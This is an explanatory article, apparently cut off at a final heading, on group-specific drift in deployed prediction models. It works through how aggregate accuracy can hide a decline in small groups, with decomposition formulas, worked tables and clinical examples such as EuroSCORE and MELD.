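# Group-specific drift and unequal error in deployed AI systems

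## The claim and the terms it uses

Many AI systems make predictions about people, such as whether a patient will survive an operation, whether a borrower will repay, or whether a post breaks a platform's rules. Developers usually fit such a system to records of past cases and then leave it in service for months or years. Circumstances change in that time, and the predictions often get worse, which engineers call drift. They usually check for it by periodically comparing predictions with outcomes and tracking one figure for everybody, such as the share of correct predictions. Group-specific drift occurs when the quality of the predictions changes at different rates, or in different directions, for different groups of people.

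EuroSCORE, a formula that estimates a patient's chance of dying in hospital after heart surgery, is a well-documented case of ordinary drift. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, describe its performance on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average estimate was 5.6%, or about 1.4 predicted deaths for each actual one. By the end, deaths had fallen to 2.8% but the average estimate had risen to 7.6%, or about 2.7 predicted deaths for each actual one. The formula still ranked patients by risk as well as before. Its c-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had a higher estimate than one who survived, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic fall.

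All of these figures are averages over everyone who had an operation. If survival had improved mostly among patients under seventy, the estimates would have become far too pessimistic for them and stayed roughly right for older patients, but the averages could have been the same. The question is whether a single average can show that a model fitted once to everyone's records is losing accuracy faster for some people than for others.

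### How to score a prediction

A *pooled model* is a single model fitted to data from all groups. A *frozen model* is one left unchanged after deployment. A *group* is any set of cases that share a feature, such as sex, race, dialect, age or neighbourhood. A *label* is the correct answer, which becomes known later and can be used to score the prediction.

A hypothetical hospital illustrates the measures of error. Its model predicts the risk of a complication for each of 100 surgical patients, and staff flag everyone whose predicted risk is 50% or more.

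| Predicted risk | Patients | Had the complication | Did not | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 60 | 3 | 57 | no |
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 20 | no |
| 80% | 15 | 12 | 3 | yes |
| All | 100 | 20 | 80 | 15 patients |

*Accuracy* is the share of calls that are correct. Of 100 patients, the hospital correctly flagged 12 and correctly left 77 unflagged, so its accuracy is 89%. *Aggregate accuracy* is accuracy across all cases, regardless of group. The *true positive rate* is the share of patients with a complication whom the hospital flagged, 12 of 20, or 60%. The *false positive rate* is the share of patients without a complication whom it flagged, 3 of 80, or just under 4%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who had a complication, 12 of 15, or 80%. Accuracy alone is a weak guide here, since a hospital that flagged nobody would still be 80% accurate.

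*Calibration* is agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. It is perfect in the table: 5% of the patients with a predicted risk of 5% had a complication, and the other two rows match as well. If the model had given the fifteen high-risk patients a risk of 95% instead of 80%, staff would flag the same people and the other four measures would stay the same, but the predictions would be too high. EuroSCORE went wrong in much the same way, ranking patients well but giving inaccurate risks. Calibration matters whenever a decision depends on the predicted risk itself. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suggests a prostate biopsy when the risk of high-grade cancer reaches 10%. If the model overestimates that risk, the doctor will order many needless biopsies.

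A model can be well calibrated across a whole population and still be wrong for some groups within it. *Perioperative risk scores*, a guide to surgical prediction, warns of estimates that are inaccurate only in specific subgroups. *External validation of clinical prediction models using big datasets from e-health records* describes a check of two heart-risk scores on 1.1 million women. Both were very accurate overall, predicting 1.01 and 1.03 cases of heart disease or stroke for each case that occurred. The article still endorses TRIPOD, a reporting guideline that says researchers should also test a model by age or sex, because testing everyone together can hide its deficiencies.

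A *group gap* is the difference between two groups on one stated measure. The measure has to be stated because the gap in calibration can shrink over the same years that the gap in accuracy grows.

### How the data can change

"Drift" can refer to a change in the data a system receives or a change in its performance on that data. The data can change without affecting the system's errors. Four kinds of change in the data recur in the literature, and they differ in what stays fixed.

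In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but their relation to outcomes stays the same. For example, when retired people move to a seaside town, the local clinic sees more patients over seventy, but a seventy-year-old with a given blood pressure has the same risk as before. If the clinic's risk model was already less accurate for older patients than for younger ones, its overall accuracy falls.

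In an *outcome shift*, or concept drift, the same inputs become associated with different outcomes. For example, an unchanged three-bedroom house sells for a different price today than it did five years ago. A model that learned the old prices is now wrong, even about houses like those in its training data.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"*, divide any change in average error between these two kinds. Let Z₀(x) be the average error, in the old conditions, on cases with inputs x, and let Z₁(x) be the same thing in the new conditions. Write E₀ for an average over the old mix of inputs and E₁ for an average over the new mix. Then

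change in average error = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀].

The bracket holds the old errors fixed and swaps in the new inputs, so it gives the part due to covariate shift. The last term holds the new inputs fixed and swaps in the new errors, so it gives the part due to outcome shift. The same sum works within any one group, and covariate shift can raise the error in one group while outcome shift raises it in another.

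In a *prevalence shift*, the outcome becomes more or less common, but cases with a given outcome look the same as before. For example, more people in a waiting room have flu in January than in July, but flu causes the same fever and cough in both months. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study prevalence shifts that differ between groups. They imagine a hospital that trains a model on data from 2019. By 2023, the disease has become much more common in one demographic group, for environmental reasons, and no more common in another. Prevalence shift overlaps with outcome shift because the same input now goes with a different outcome: a cough is more likely to mean flu in January than in July. But in a prevalence shift, the illness itself looks the same. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic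 fairness* (2025) uses the term *presentation shift* for cases where the illness is equally common but looks different, though it applies the term to differences between groups, not changes over time.

A *group-mix change* alters only the share of cases that come from each group. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* (Davis, Walsh and Matheny, 2022) describes an example from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which runs a model that estimates a patient's risk of suicidal thoughts or a suicide attempt within 30 days. The team tracks how many flagged patients staff must screen to find one true case, which is one divided by the positive predictive value. In the first year the monthly median was 19. In February 2021 the hospital began to apply the model to a much broader set of patients, and the median jumped to 136. Among the original kind of patient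 it was 22. Positive predictive value had thus dropped from about 5% to under 1% overall but barely changed for the original kind of patient, so the overall figure alone would have made it look as if the model had failed.

A change in the mix of groups can also explain less of a decline in accuracy than it seems to. Since 2002 American transplant centres have ranked candidates for a new liver by a score called MELD, which *From MASLD to MELD 3.0* traces to a tool for predicting 90-day deaths after one liver procedure. *Liver Transplantation as a Cornerstone Treatment for Acute-On-Chronic Liver Failure* reports that the score's c-statistic fell from 0.80 in 2002 to 0.71 in 2016 among 120,156 patients on the waiting list. Godfrey, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Predictive Power of MELD is Decreasing*, noted that the share of patients with hepatitis C had dropped from 35% to 22%, that the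 score works better for them (0.76 against 0.74), and that this may have contributed to the decline. It can't have contributed much, because weighting those two figures by the old and new shares gives a fall of only about 0.003, out of 0.09. (The calculation is rough, since c-statistics do not average exactly.) A finer division of patients might explain more, since the medical news site MDedge reports that the score does worst in the fast-growing group whose liver disease comes from alcohol or fatty liver. Mahmud and Goldberg (2019), in *Declining predictive performance of the MELD*, suspect changes in clinical practice, since deaths on the waiting list had also been falling.

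### What group-specific drift is not

Drift develops after launch, so even a careful test at launch cannot find it. A gap that already existed at launch is not drift. For example, OPTN, the network that runs organ allocation in the United States, says that liver allocation had a disparity between the sexes ever since the original MELD score came into use. Its revised score, planned for July 2023, gives female candidates 1.33 extra points. The disparity is a serious fault that lasted two decades, but a careful test in 2002 could have found it.

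A model that declines equally for everyone does not show group-specific drift. If accuracy falls from 85% to 80% for both women and men, the model needs attention, but the gap between the groups is still zero. *Emerging algorithmic bias* (Davis, Dorn and colleagues, 2025), a ten-year study of surgical risk models, found this pattern for hospital readmissions, where performance declined overall while the gaps between Black and White patients held steady. The average measures this kind of decline well because it changes as much as each group's performance does.

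The model itself can also change. Many organisations now use a *served model*, which a provider runs and others reach only by its name through an interface. The provider can alter it without telling them. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, distinguishes version drift, where the provider keeps the same model behind the name but delivers it differently (with new safety filters, for example), from product drift, where the provider replaces or withdraws the model. Either can widen a group gap even when the people concerned and their circumstances stay the same. In principle, a simple check is to keep a set of old inputs and send them in again. If the answers differ by more than the model's ordinary randomness, the model has changed.

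When drift narrows the gap between two groups, reporting only the gap can make a decline look like progress. If accuracy falls from 90% to 84% for one group over ten years and stays at 82% for the other, the gap shrinks from eight points to two, but neither group is better off. Something similar happened with the surgical study's pneumonia model, whose calibration worsened for men until it was closer to what it had been for women.

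### Where the term comes from

The idea is a little older than the name. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial monitoring service with an alarm for "bias drift", such as when a home-loan model becomes biased because the population of buyers changes. *FairCanary* (Ghosh, Shanbhag and Wilson, 2021) proposes tracking the distribution of a model's scores in each protected group and treating a growing distance between groups as a sign of unfairness. This method is convenient because it needs no labels, but it measures predictions rather than errors. It could therefore flag a model as unfair when one group's scores rise correctly, for example because a disease has become more common in that group.

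In a 2022 paper, Davis, Walsh and Matheny defined "fairness drift" as "differential performance drift across subpopulations", in one sentence of a list of open questions about maintaining clinical models. The 2025 study by Davis and colleagues treated fairness drift as something measurable and broadened the term. It could now arise from unequal changes in the data or from updating the model, even when the update was meant as a repair.

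By 2026 the term was also being used outside medicine. Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, a study of property tax in and around Chicago, applies it to official home values that stay fixed while the market moves, and finds that unfairness can grow or shrink with no change in the algorithm. (Liu credits the term to the 2025 paper, but it is three years older.) This use broadens the term, because the home values are predictions that do not change between reassessments, whereas a frozen clinical model still makes a new prediction for every new patient. In other recent work, researchers assume the phenomenon occurs and study how to audit it. For instance, Ceross and Zhu (2026), in *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, compare updated models with their frozen originals to see whether an audit can reliably detect that an update has changed a gap.

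### The claim in four premises

The worry that an average hides unequal decline is really four claims, and a reader can test each of them.

1. Groups change differently: over some period the data shift more, or in another way, for one group than for another.
2. A pooled model's errors respond differently: the unequal change in the data produces an unequal change in performance.
3. The average does not show it: aggregate accuracy stays level, or moves too little for anyone to worry.
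4. Those in charge look only at the average.

Anyone with dated records can check whether groups change differently, without examining the model, by comparing each group's inputs and outcome rates in one year with those in another. Asiaee and Aryan say that such changes often differ between groups, and Singh and colleagues say that the resulting decline is "rarely uniform". Both statements are meant to motivate new methods, and neither establishes how often groups change differently or how large the differences are. That requires long records from particular systems, and in some of those systems all groups will have changed together.

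Data can change unequally across groups without errors changing unequally. A model may already use the input that changed, and use it correctly, in which case its predictions adjust automatically. Whether a change in errors appears also depends on the measure. Asiaee and Aryan prove that in a pure prevalence shift, each group's true and false positive rates stay the same, while positive predictive value can change considerably. Someone tracking the gap in true positive rates would correctly report no change in that gap.

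Average accuracy can hide a decline in one group mostly because the group is small. Singh and colleagues imagine a readmission model that is 85% accurate in one hospital and 83% accurate in another. Few people would act on a two-point difference, but a 20-point drop in a group that makes up a tenth of the patients could account for all of it. If the group is half the patients, or its decline is steep enough, the average falls enough to signal a problem but does not show which group is affected.

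The last premise is about institutions, and the evidence for it is mixed. It seems to hold in clinical prediction. Davis and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current practice maintains one model for the entire patient population through what may be called *population-level updates*, meaning retraining or recalibration that someone triggers and judges by performance across all patients together. The American College of Surgeons retrains its quality benchmarking model twice a year and has repeatedly updated its public risk calculator, but Davis and colleagues report that it has not used fairness to decide when to update or whether an update worked. *KAISEN* (2026), which proposes an auditing method for clinical models, adds that most of the audit literature tests a model at a single point in time. However, Amazon's customers have for years been able to set an alarm on bias measures. The premise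 is false for those who do, though the tool's existence does not show that many of them use it.

Measuring accuracy separately for each group may not be enough to detect drift either. *Connecting Algorithmic Fairness to Quality Dimensions in Machine Learning in Official Statistics* (2024) points out that drift may be harder to detect when it occurs mainly, or first, in a small protected group. A hospital that sees thirty patients from such a group each year could report the system's accuracy for them annually and still be unable to tell a decline from random variation.

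## How an average can stay level while a group loses accuracy

Aggregate accuracy is the average of the groups' accuracies, weighted by each group's share of the cases. The largest groups therefore dominate the figure, as *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) points out about language models that stand in for survey respondents. A steep decline in a small group barely lowers the average, and a slight improvement in a large group can cancel the drop. The average can even rise while every group gets worse, if a larger share of the cases comes from groups with higher accuracy.

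### Separating accuracy from mix

Suppose every case belongs to exactly one group. Write w for a group's share of the cases, a for its accuracy, and Σ for a sum over all the groups. Then

aggregate accuracy = Σ w·a.

Let Δw and Δa be the changes in a group's share and accuracy between two dates. Multiplying out the new values and subtracting the old ones gives

change in aggregate accuracy = Σ w·Δa + Σ a·Δw + Σ Δw·Δa,

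where w and a are the old values. The first sum is the change that would have occurred if every group had kept its old share. The second is the change if every group had kept its old accuracy. The last sum, called the cross term, counts only groups whose share and accuracy both changed.

Demographers have long used this kind of split. Vaupel and Canudas-Romo's *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components* applies it to death rates, which can rise because people of a given age become more likely to die or because the population gets older.

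The cross term can be large, and the analyst has to decide whether to attribute it to accuracy or to the mix of groups. Suppose two groups both start at 90% accuracy. The smaller one doubles its share from 8% to 16% while its accuracy falls to 75%, and the larger one stays at 90%. The average falls by 2.4 points. The first sum accounts for 1.2 points, the second for none, and the cross term for the other 1.2. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* (2026) describes a classic method from demography that measures changes in rates at the new shares, which here would attribute all 2.4 points to accuracy. Using the old shares instead would attribute half of the fall to accuracy and half to the mix. *Decomposition scheme matters more than you may think* (2021) warns that this choice can change the answer considerably.

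How much the cross term matters depends on the data. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (Wang, Wei and Wang, 2026) studied how much of the work in American job adverts generative AI could speed up, and kept the cross term separate. The cross term made up 8.5% of the change across all jobs but 21.6% among junior ones.

A neutral choice is to give half the cross term to each part, which amounts to using the midpoint of the old and new values:

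change in aggregate accuracy = Σ (midpoint of w)·Δa + Σ (midpoint of a)·Δw.

In the example above, accuracy then accounts for 1.8 points of the fall and the mix for 0.6. The Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a manual for social scientists, also leaves no cross term, because the results are easier to interpret without one.

The same arithmetic works for other rates if each group is weighted by its share of the rate's denominator. For the true positive rate, that is the group's share of the real positives, and for positive predictive value, it is the group's share of the flagged cases. The arithmetic does not work for the c-statistic, because that is calculated from pairs of patients, and some pairs contain patients from two different groups.

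### A gain that cancels a loss

Suppose 92% of a model's cases come from a large group and 8% from a small one, and the model starts at 90% accuracy for both. Accuracy for the small group then falls to 75%, which by itself would lower the average by 1.2 points (8% of 15). Over the same period, accuracy for the large group rises by 1.3 points, which adds about 1.2 points to the average (92% of 1.3), so the average stays at about 90%.

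| | Cases | Accuracy before | Errors before | Accuracy after | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 9,200 | 90% | 920 | 91.3% | 800 |
| Small group | 800 | 90% | 80 | 75% | 200 |
| All | 10,000 | 90% | 1,000 | 90% | 1,000 |

The average and the total number of errors are unchanged, but the large group now has 120 fewer errors and the small group has 120 more. The small group now accounts for 20% of the errors, though it makes up only 8% of the cases. This doesn't require unusual circumstances. A slightly better data feed might produce the large group's 1.3-point gain.

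Reporting the average size of the score changes alongside the net change would expose the cancellation. Reynolds (2026) distinguishes the two measures in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Gains offset losses in the net change, but both add to the average size. In the table, the net change is zero and the average size, weighted by group, is 2.4 points.

Reynolds also gives a measured case in which other researchers scored language models on benchmark questions with and without added irrelevant text, across 32 model-benchmark pairs. The median net change was 0.7 points, but the median size of the change per question was 6.8 points. These changes were measured on questions rather than groups of people, and some of the movement is random. When Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) reran an unaltered model in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, 1.3% of its answers switched between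 right and wrong. Showing that changes cancel between whole groups of people would take separate evidence, because random changes to individual answers mostly cancel out within a large group.

### When every group gets worse and the average rises

Suppose two groups of equal size have accuracies of 95% and 75%, so the average is 85%. If each group's accuracy then falls by one percentage point while the more accurate group grows from 50% to 70% of the cases, the average rises to 88% (70% of 94 plus 30% of 74).

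So the average has risen by three points although the model has become less accurate for both groups. In the split, the fall in accuracy subtracts one point and the change in mix adds four, because 20% of the cases have moved from the harder group to one where accuracy is 20 points higher. The cross term is zero because both groups lost the same amount of accuracy.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when one divides a population. One of its examples is early Covid-19 data, in which the share of known cases who died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group. Italy's overall rate was higher because a larger share of its known cases were at the ages when the disease was most dangerous.

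*Can you Trust the Trend* (2018) reports a reversal over time in data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Overall, answers that people write later in a session are more likely to be accepted as the best answer. Among sessions of the same length, however, later answers are less likely to be accepted. The overall trend rises because only long sessions have late answers, and answers from long sessions are accepted more often.

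Simpson's paradox cannot occur if the mix of groups is the same in both conditions, a result the Stanford entry states as a theorem. For a deployed model, the conditions are the earlier and later dates. If every group's accuracy falls and the groups' shares stay fixed, the average must fall too. The cancellation in the table is therefore not an example of the paradox, since the shares never changed and one group's accuracy improved.

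People sometimes use the term "Simpson's paradox" more loosely. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) compares language models before and after training aimed at reducing particular biases. It finds no harm overall but significant declines in ambiguous contexts for questions about physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability, and it attributes the contrast to Simpson's paradox. If the models answered the same questions both times, as is usual with a benchmark, the mix of questions did not change, and the average hid the declines because other results diluted them or gains elsewhere offset them.

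Moving a share of cases from one group to another changes the average only by that share times the difference in accuracy between the two groups. The falling share of hepatitis C patients could therefore explain little of the MELD score's decline in accuracy, because the score worked only slightly better for them than for other patients. If the best group's new accuracy is below the worst group's old accuracy, no change in mix can keep the average from falling.

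Full reversals may be rare. The Stanford entry cites simulations in which they occurred in at most about 3% of randomly generated tables, though it notes that real data may not resemble those tables. An average can partly hide a decline under much less extreme conditions. If a change in the mix of groups raised the average by four points, a five-point decline in every group would appear as a one-point decline overall, which could easily go unaddressed.

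### How much an alarm can miss

Many monitoring schemes raise an alarm when average performance falls by more than a chosen amount. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) formulates this alarm as a test of whether old performance minus new performance exceeds a threshold τ, which the user sets at the smallest drop that matters clinically. The paper proposes a separate test for errors that start to concentrate in particular groups, because the average can hide them.

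How much it can mask follows from the weights. Suppose the shares stay fixed, a group with share w loses d points, and everyone else gains u points on average. The average falls by w·d − (1 − w)·u. The alarm stays silent as long as this is no more than τ, so the largest loss it can miss is

d = (τ + (1 − w)·u) / w.

If the other groups' accuracy doesn't change, u is zero and the largest hidden loss is τ divided by the group's share; the hidden loss can be larger if their accuracy improves. The table gives the largest hidden loss in percentage points, and "any" means that the group's accuracy could fall to zero.

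| Group's share | 1-point alarm, others unchanged | 1-point alarm, others gain 1 point | 2-point alarm, others unchanged | 2-point alarm, others gain 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | any | any | any | any |
| 5% | 20 | 39 | 40 | 59 |
| 10% | 10 | 19 | 20 | 29 |
| 50% | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

An alarm on average accuracy gives almost no protection to a group that makes up 1% of the cases. If a model went from being right about 90% of that group's cases to being wrong about all of them, the average would fall by only 0.9 points. The same alarm works quite well for a group that makes up half the cases.

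A favourable change in mix raises these limits further. In the example where the easier group grew to 70%, the change in mix added four points to the average, so both groups could each have lost five points without setting off a one-point alarm.

An alarm on the average would have to go off at a drop of 0.25 points to catch a five-point loss in a group with 5% of the cases. In most settings, ordinary random variation would trigger it constantly. Kübler and colleagues confirmed a decline of 0.3 points by putting the same 20,000 or so questions to both versions of a model, but a hospital cannot make that comparison because it cannot treat the same patients twice.

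The effect shown by the arithmetic also appears in simulations. In *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024) altered census data so that an income model became wrong about many women under 36 who worked in the private sector, about a tenth of the people in the data. The model's accuracy for these women dropped sharply, but its overall accuracy hardly changed. In further tests with other groups, standard detectors based on overall performance caught nearly every decline when the affected group made up at least 10% of the data, but did much worse when it was smaller. A statistical test can therefore detect a change in overall performance that a person looking at a chart would ignore, but only if the affected group is large enough. Because the changes were artificial, the experiments don't show how often accuracy declines in this way for real groups.

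### When the average is a good guide

The average works well when the groups are large, their accuracy declines together and their shares of the cases are stable. Because it uses all the available cases, it can also establish a shared decline sooner than any one group's figures could.

Kübler and colleagues demonstrate both sides of this with compressed versions of language models, which are cheaper to run but may be less accurate. They compared a test that pools all the questions with a test that looks for the worst-hit task. In one version of the model Llama 3.1 8B, the decline was spread over several large tasks, and the pooled test gave much the stronger evidence: odds of about one in 59,000 that chance alone would produce such a fall, against one in 1,100 for the worst-task test. In another version, overall accuracy fell by just 0.11 points, which chance would produce about one time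 in five. The fall in the worst-hit task was a one-in-seventy event. (The team tested over a dozen versions, so one result like that could be luck.)

Another advantage of the pooled test is that nobody has to decide what the groups are, because each case counts once however the cases are divided.

### Is a loss that small worth worrying about?

A loss too small to move the average may also be too small to matter, if only total harm counts. The number of extra errors is the number of cases times w·d, which is what the average reflects. In the table of 10,000 cases, there were no extra errors. Someone who cared only about the total, and thought all errors equally bad, would have no reason to object to the change.

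Harm per person is d alone. For each member of the small group, the chance of an error rose from one in ten to one in four, and it would have risen just as much if the group had been ten times larger. A doctor deciding whether to trust a prediction about a patient from that group needs this figure, which the average doesn't show. Singh and colleagues build this distinction into their test for unequal decline. A standard way to compare two sets of data would multiply each group's change in error by the group's size, so small groups would count for little. They divide by the size instead, which they say is for fairness.

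The total harm can be considerable when a system makes enough decisions. If it makes ten million a year, a ten-point loss of accuracy on 1% of them adds 10,000 errors a year, but average accuracy falls by only a tenth of a point.

If a group can be any size, every new error is a 100-point loss in accuracy for a group of one, and there will always be something to report. Singh and colleagues therefore have an expert choose in advance the smallest group and the smallest loss worth investigating. They warn that people who get alarms about negligible changes learn to ignore alarms. The cut-offs are judgements about what matters, but they keep the size of the group separate from the size of the loss, whereas a threshold on the average combines the two.

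### Two substitutes for the plain average

The simplest alternative is to give every group equal weight. In the cancellation example, the equal-weight average falls from 90% to about 83%, a drop few people would overlook. In the Simpson's paradox example, it correctly falls, from 85% to 84%, because a change in the mix of groups doesn't affect it.

But in an equal-weight average, gains in some groups still cancel losses in others, regardless of group size. If the group with 92% of the cases lost five points and the group with 8% gained five, the equal-weight average would not move, while the plain average would fall by 4.2 points. Each group's weight also becomes small when there are many groups. With twenty groups, each has a weight of 5%, so an alarm that triggers when the average falls by more than one point can miss a 20-point loss in any one of them.

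The result also depends on how the groups are defined. Suppose an analyst splits the large group in the cancellation example into four regions, all with the same accuracy. The small group's weight drops from a half to a fifth, and the fall in the equal-weight average shrinks from nearly seven points to two, even though the split changes nothing about the model or its users.

The other common substitute is the accuracy of the worst-off group. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* recommends reporting it beside the average because it describes the people errors are most likely to harm. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of how models handle rare facts, says that this figure often differs sharply from the average and that public leaderboards rarely include it. In the cancellation example, the worst-off group's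 accuracy falls immediately from 90% to 75%.

The worst group's score, however, does not show drift in groups that remain above it. If two groups start at 95% and 75% accuracy, the first could drop 19 points, to 76%, and the worst group's score would still be 75%.

The worst group's score can also exaggerate a failure. Some groups are harder to predict for reasons that have little to do with the model, such as how common the outcome is. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups of patients in whom a model was worse at detecting an enlarged heart. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups, but the share of patients with the condition ranged from 8% to 61%, and a model can be highly accurate where a condition is rare while missing most of the cases. Accuracy differed significantly from that of other patients in eight of 17 groups,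 but only one group had a significantly different c-statistic, which measures how well the model ranks patients and does not depend on how common the condition is. That group also had the largest gap in accuracy, so the worst score did point to a real problem here. Chance can exaggerate a failure too, because the group that scores worst often does so partly through bad luck. Reynolds suggests using half the data to pick the worst cases and the other half to score them.

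A better measure of drift is the largest drop in accuracy in any group since launch, which compares each group with its own past. It would show the 19-point drop that the worst group's score does not. However, it shows no change for a group that the model has always served badly. Reynolds constructed data in which the worst tenth of the items had an expected loss of 0.80, on a scale from 0 to 1, both before and after. The measure of change was 0.001, and the measure of current loss was 0.79. Finding both new and old failures therefore requires reporting the two measures separately.

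## Why groups drift apart, and which measures of error show it

Developers usually fit a pooled model by choosing the settings with the lowest average error over all the training records. Like aggregate accuracy, that average weights each group by its share of the records, so a group that supplies 8% of them has little influence on the fit. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a model that must make the same prediction for everyone, when the true value is −1 for everyone in one group and +1 for everyone in the other. If the penalty is the square of the error, the best prediction is the mean. With 92% of people at −1, the mean is −0.84, and the penalty is about 0.03 in the large group and 3.4 in the small one. If the penalty is the absolute size of the error, the best prediction is exactly −1, and the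 small group has no influence on it.

A model trained on all groups together can serve a small group well if one rule works for everyone, or if its inputs identify the group's members and there are enough records of them to learn their pattern. Otherwise, as *Non-Invasive Fairness in Learning through the Lens of Data Drift* (2023) explains, the model follows the majority's pattern and makes less reliable predictions for a minority whose pattern differs.

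Small groups are more exposed to drift because fewer past records cover the circumstances their members may later move into. Being small does not make a group's circumstances change faster, and a poor fit at launch is not itself drift. Suppose a lender has records of 10,000 past loans, 9,900 to a large group and 100 to a small one, and one in five borrowers in each group is self-employed. The large group then has 1,980 loans to self-employed people and the small group has 20. If many more of the small group's members become self-employed, 20 loans are too few to show whether self-employment carries the same risk for them as for other people, but the pooled model in effect assumes that it does.

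Some inputs are only proxies for what matters, and a proxy can stop working for one group alone. A hospital's model might treat frequent past visits as a sign of serious illness. If the only clinic in one neighbourhood closes, the residents make fewer visits without being any healthier, and the model underestimates their risk. Refitting the model to newer records might not help the neighbourhood much, since most of those records come from places where visits still indicate illness as they did before.

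### Splitting one group's change in error

The lender's small group could lose accuracy because more of its members are self-employed, or because self-employed members have become harder to predict. Singh and colleagues separate the two by applying their split of average error to one group at a time:

change in the group's average loss = (E₁[Z₀ | A] − E₀[Z₀ | A]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀ | A].

Here A is the group, and the loss is the penalty for a prediction. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, the average loss is the error rate. As before, Z₀ and Z₁ are the average losses for given inputs under the old and new conditions. E₀ and E₁ are again averages over the old and new inputs, but now include only inputs from the group's members. The bracket is the covariate part, and the last term is the outcome part.

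| Members of the small group | Share before | Error before | Share after | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 80% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| Self-employed | 20% | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 8% | 100% | 17.5% |

The group's error rate rises by 9.5 points. With the new shares and the old error rates, it would have been 12.5%, so the covariate part is 4.5 points and the outcome part is the other 5. This split depends on the order of the steps, for the same reason that a cross term appears when both the mix of groups and their accuracy change. If the error rates are changed first, the outcome part is 2 points and the covariate part is 7.5.

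*The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023) expresses the gap between two groups in new conditions as the old gap plus the difference in how much the shift affected each group. For example, if two groups of borrowers both start at an 8% error rate, and one rises to 17.5% while the other stays at 8%, the gap grows from zero to 9.5 points.

Separating the covariate part from the outcome part helps in choosing a repair, and Singh and colleagues base a statistical test on this split. More records of self-employed borrowers from before the change could reduce the covariate part, but reducing the outcome part requires records from after the change. Calculating the two parts also requires old cases with the inputs that people have now. If nobody in the group was self-employed before the change, there is no record of how well the model would have done on such borrowers, so the two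 parts cannot be separated.

### When only the prevalence changes

Prevalence is the share of a group that has the outcome, such as a disease. Asiaee and Aryan state their assumption about prevalence shifts as an equation. Let X stand for a person's inputs, Y for the outcome (1 for people who have it, 0 for people who do not) and g for the group. Then, for each group and each outcome,

P(X | Y, g) after the change = P(X | Y, g) before it.

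The prevalence in each group, written π, can change freely, and so can the groups' sizes.

The equation explains why a group's true and false positive rates cannot change. A frozen model is a fixed rule that turns inputs into scores. If the sick people in a group have the same spread of inputs as before, they have the same spread of scores, so the same share of them (the true positive rate) scores above the threshold for a flag. The same argument applies to healthy people and the false positive rate. Since it works for any threshold, the c-statistic within each group stays the same too. Two groups whose rates were equal at launch, a condition fairness researchers call equalized odds, will still have equal rates.

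Other measures combine sick and healthy people, so they depend on how many there are of each. One is the *acceptance rate*, the share of a group that the model flags. (The name comes from settings such as lending, where a flag means approval.) Write t for the true positive rate and f for the false positive rate. Then

acceptance rate = π·t + (1 − π)·f,

positive predictive value = π·t / (π·t + (1 − π)·f),

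accuracy = π·t + (1 − π)·(1 − f).

Suppose a model flags 80% of the sick people in a group and 10% of the healthy ones, and prevalence rises from 10% to 30%. The table shows the results for 1,000 members of the group.

| | Prevalence 10% | Prevalence 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Sick people, and how many the model flags | 100, flags 80 (80%) | 300, flags 240 (80%) |
| Healthy people, and how many the model flags | 900, flags 90 (10%) | 700, flags 70 (10%) |
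| Acceptance rate | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 310 of 1,000 (31%) |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170 (47%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |
| Accuracy | 890 of 1,000 (89%) | 870 of 1,000 (87%) |
| Sick people the model misses | 20 | 60 |

If a second group has the same error rates and its prevalence stays at 10%, the gap in true positive rates is still zero, but the accuracy gap is now 2 points, the acceptance rate gap is 14 points, and the predictive value gap is 30 points. So whether the model has drifted for this group depends on which measure its owner tracks.

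We can't judge the model by taking any of these numbers at face value. Predictive value rose only because the disease became more common. Accuracy fell because the model is better at recognising healthy people than sick ones, and there are now more sick people. If it had been better with sick people, accuracy would have risen. The true positive rate did not change, but the model now misses three times as many sick people, which is what a doctor in charge of the group would notice.

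Calibration also fails. By Bayes' rule, each person's odds of having the disease rise by the same factor as the group's overall odds, which increase almost fourfold, from 1:9 to 3:7. If the model was well calibrated before, a person it assigns a 20% risk now has a risk of about 49%.

True and false positive rates are stable only within groups. Suppose a model flags 80% of sick people in one group and 60% in another of the same size, and both groups have a prevalence of 10%. The overall true positive rate is 70%. If prevalence in the second group rises to 30%, that group supplies three quarters of the sick people and the overall rate falls to 65%, though neither group's rate has changed. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) shows that the overall rates are unaffected by the mix of groups among sick and healthy people if and only if the groups' rates are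 equal.

### Why equal acceptance rates rarely last

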